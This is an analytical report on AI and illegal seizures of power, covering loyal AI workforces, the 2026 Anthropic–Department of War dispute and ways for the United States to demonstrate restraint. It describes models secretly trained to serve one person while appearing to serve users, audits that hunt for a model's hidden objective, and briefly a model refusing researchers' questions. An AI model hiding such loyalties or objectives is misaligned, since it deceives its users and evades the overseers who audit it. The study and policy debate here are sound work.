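The most visible risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, but it would remove another person who could have refused an order. If he then ignored an election result, too few people might be left in important posts to stop him.

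Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. An executive or a foreign spy could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty to them, and an army might eventually install systems with the same loyalty.

The third mechanism is exclusive access. A company or agency with much better AI than anyone else could set millions of copies to work for a few people on hacking, weapons and political strategy. Companies already hold back some models for months, so outsiders might not know such a model existed.

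Davidson and his co-authors recommend training models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including heads of state and the developer's own executives. They also want outside auditors to check models for secret loyalties, security to prevent insiders from altering a model unnoticed, and several independent bodies to have access to the same capabilities. An army could buy from several developers so that its units do not all share one hidden loyalty.

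Audits can uncover a model's hidden objective, at least in favourable conditions. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with such an objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it. An outside auditor would therefore need much more access than companies usually give, and even a well-equipped team might miss the objective of a model that was better at hiding it.

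Retraining can remove a model's rules against helping with coups, just as it can remove any other refusal. These rules also require the model to judge what is legal. If two candidates each claimed to have won an election, an army of law-abiding machines would have to decide which one was its commander. Some officials would object to giving a machine, or the company that trained it, that power over an elected leader.

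### Whether democracy would survive superintelligence

A stronger claim is that superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy, no matter who built it. The argument is that democracy survives because nobody is strong enough to defeat everyone else. Suppose the head of an American government project decides to keep its superintelligence for himself. The superintelligence could defeat any troops the president sent, and nobody could enforce a law that Congress passed to stop him. Democracy might continue, but only for as long as he allowed it. The same would be true if a company's chief executive or the president were in control.

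If this is right, it matters much less whether the first holder is a democracy. Amadori and colleagues raise a milder form of the problem, noting that a state might not remain internally stable after winning an AI race.

The claim depends on the strongest version of premise 1, in which one system can defeat an army almost immediately. It also assumes that one person or a small group controls that system, although a real project would have thousands of staff and several rivals close behind. Armies in most democracies could already overthrow their governments but don't. That is only partly reassuring, because soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup and machines might not be able to.

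Two developments could prevent this outcome. One is slow progress, with control of AI widely distributed at every stage and no new generation able to overpower all copies of the previous one. But wide distribution would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. The other is a superintelligence that protects citizens' rights and refuses orders to violate them. Lawmakers would have to require this, and arrange for outsiders to check it, before anyone became too powerful to regulate. The system would also have to resist later attempts to change its values, which would make any mistake in them permanent. For example, an unalterable machine built in 1800 to defend the American constitution as it then stood would have defended slavery.

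### Anthropic and the defence department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over limits on the government's use of Claude. The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms allowed the defence department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

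In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values, and said some of it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The limit on weapons was at least partly provisional, because he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them and the necessary oversight did not exist.

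Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave it three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers that might expose its systems to sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it.

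Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the defence department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. The morning after the signing, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said they were "very close here". Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts.

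The government had relied on two laws, so two courts heard the case. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the law in question, which is about sabotage by an adversary, did not cover Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

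A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, under this second law, the majority required only a reasonable concern about risk, not evidence of bad intent. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had discussed a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it.

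The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found that Hegseth had acted because contract negotiations failed, not because of anything Anthropic said in public. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors.

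On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the ruling stands, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, and its contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

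### A company as a check on a government

Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI. Harris and Cho record in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. A refusal is a strong check only if all the leading companies refuse, or if the refusing company's model is much better than the others.

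Anthropic did have some leverage of that kind. It can't alter a copy of Claude that the government already has, but it can decline to supply the next one. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaboration on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun using it, according to news reports. As a company's models improve, a government finds it harder to do without the company, and that dependence also makes the company harder for voters and courts to control.

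Anthropic could also afford a fight. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November. A smaller company might have given in. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials argued that AI developers would be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to the same designation.

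Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the military operates is still serious. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people who admire Anthropic's refusal would dislike Musk's, but in both cases a private owner limited what a government could do to defend itself.

Anthropic replies that it never tried to direct military operations, and that a seller can say what its product is unfit for. This defence is strong for autonomous weapons, because the developer probably knows best how reliable its model is. It is weaker for surveillance, where the company was enforcing its own view of what the law should be. An act of Congress would be a better limit in both cases, because it would bind every supplier and would not depend on who ran Anthropic.

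Neither of the disputed limits gave much protection to people outside the United States. The surveillance rule covered Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. According to an Al Jazeera report relayed by Adevărul, the American forces that captured Venezuela's president in January had used Claude. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have restrained the government much more at home than abroad.

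### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten their survival. They call such a threat "trampling". They doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. But a rival that feared the United States would gain one might strike first, so reassuring rivals would make Americans safer too.

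Pointing out that private companies build the models would not be enough. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic would support that view.

Reassurance is difficult for two reasons, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The first is that a promise made today has to hold after the United States has become far more powerful, when penalties that now seem large may look trivial. The second is that American intentions could change, through an election or because power changes the people who have it.

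They illustrate the difficulty with a simple game in which the rival doesn't know whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. If the rival attacks early, each side loses c. If the rival waits and the United States tramples it, the rival loses V, which is larger than c. The rival should expect to do better by attacking only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above c/V.

Suppose war would be 30 per cent as bad for the rival as being trampled. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to persuade it that the chance of using that advantage was below 30 per cent. But if the rival thought there was a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, the risk of being trampled would be at most 25 per cent. The rival would then do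 better to wait than to go to war, even if it were certain that the United States would use any advantage it gained. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when rivals are uncertain.

A promise conveys little information in this game because an aggressive government would also make one to avoid an attack. It works only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by dominating its rival. Money already spent on a gesture doesn't change that gain. If domination is worth 100 and a government has spent 20 on appearing peaceful, it would still be 100 better off dominating than holding back.

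Patell and Guest discuss a wide range of measures but don't grade them, so the last column is a rough judgement based on the weaknesses they identify.

| Measure | What the United States would do | How far it would convince a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Repeat its assurances and stress shared benefits, such as cures for disease | Slightly, because talk costs nothing |
| Appointments | Give senior posts to people with a record of respecting sovereignty | Slightly, because a president can replace them |
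| Rules for AI models | Train models to refuse to violate other countries' sovereignty | Slightly, unless the rival can check that nobody has retrained them or built others in secret |
| Oversight of secret weapons | Tell more members of Congress about weapons developed with AI | Slightly, and the announcement might itself cause alarm |
| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Somewhat, if Congress could enforce it |
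| Escrow | Keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, and lose them if it breaks its promise | Considerably, if the loss were large enough and it could not take the chips back by force |
| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Considerably, if they made up most of its arsenal and nobody could deceive them |
| Automatic degradation | Let a mechanism disable its own military data centres after an American first strike | Considerably, if the rival trusted the sensors |

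A new kind of weapon could easily fall outside war powers rules written before it existed. American presidents bombed Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without prior approval from Congress, and their lawyers argued that they didn't need it. A failed 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and end within a day, in which case the bill would not have covered it.

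Escrow changes incentives more directly. The United States could keep its chips in a host country and use them over the internet, while the host stood ready to seize or destroy them. Both Washington and Beijing would have to trust the host, and it is hard to think of a country that qualifies. The chips would also have to be enormously valuable, because a country with powerful AI might soon be rich enough to replace them.

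Active shields would be difficult to design because each side would have an incentive to deceive them. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival might try to hide a real attack. Patell and Guest suggest that a simpler restriction, such as making a missile disable itself when it enters a particular country's airspace, would be easier to agree on.

Patell and Guest conclude that probably no single measure would be enough, but several together might reassure a rival that was already unsure of the danger. Only the last three measures look strong enough to reassure a rival that was sure of the danger, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept those three today.

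The Anthropic dispute probably made rules for AI models less convincing. A Chinese official reading the California court's order would learn that the American government had tried to punish a supplier for keeping two narrow limits. The order also shows that a judge ruled against the president, which is some evidence that American institutions still work, though the appeals court's decision a month later weakened it.

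### The view from Beijing and the middle powers

To leaders in Beijing, many proposals to put AI in restrained hands look like proposals for American control. Amodei's democratic coalition, for example, would use its strength to promote democracy. A promise not to conquer China would not reassure leaders who feared that an AI-run influence campaign would turn their citizens against the Communist Party. To satisfy them, the United States might have to promise to leave the Party in power, which many Americans would find hard to accept.

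China's neighbours could ask China for similar assurances. Patell and Guest leave the question of other countries to future research, but several of their measures would not transfer well. The Chinese government can't make a promise more believable by involving an independent legislature or court, because it has neither. It could still use escrow or active shields, which don't depend on trusting a country's institutions.

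Middle powers are more likely to be coerced or lose access to AI than to be conquered. Patell and Guest's definition of restraint covers only threats to a country's survival, so the United States could meet it and still use access to its models to win a trade dispute. Harris and Cho write that the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Though brief, the controls showed foreign customers that Washington could restrict their access at short notice.

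Neither American companies nor an American national project would give Brazil or India a vote. China's proposals offer them more access but no say over Chinese laboratories. A joint project would give its members a vote, though probably over a weaker model. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have much more to bargain with than most other countries, because American chip controls depend on their cooperation. They could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models, or a say in how the United States uses them, in return for enforcing those controls.
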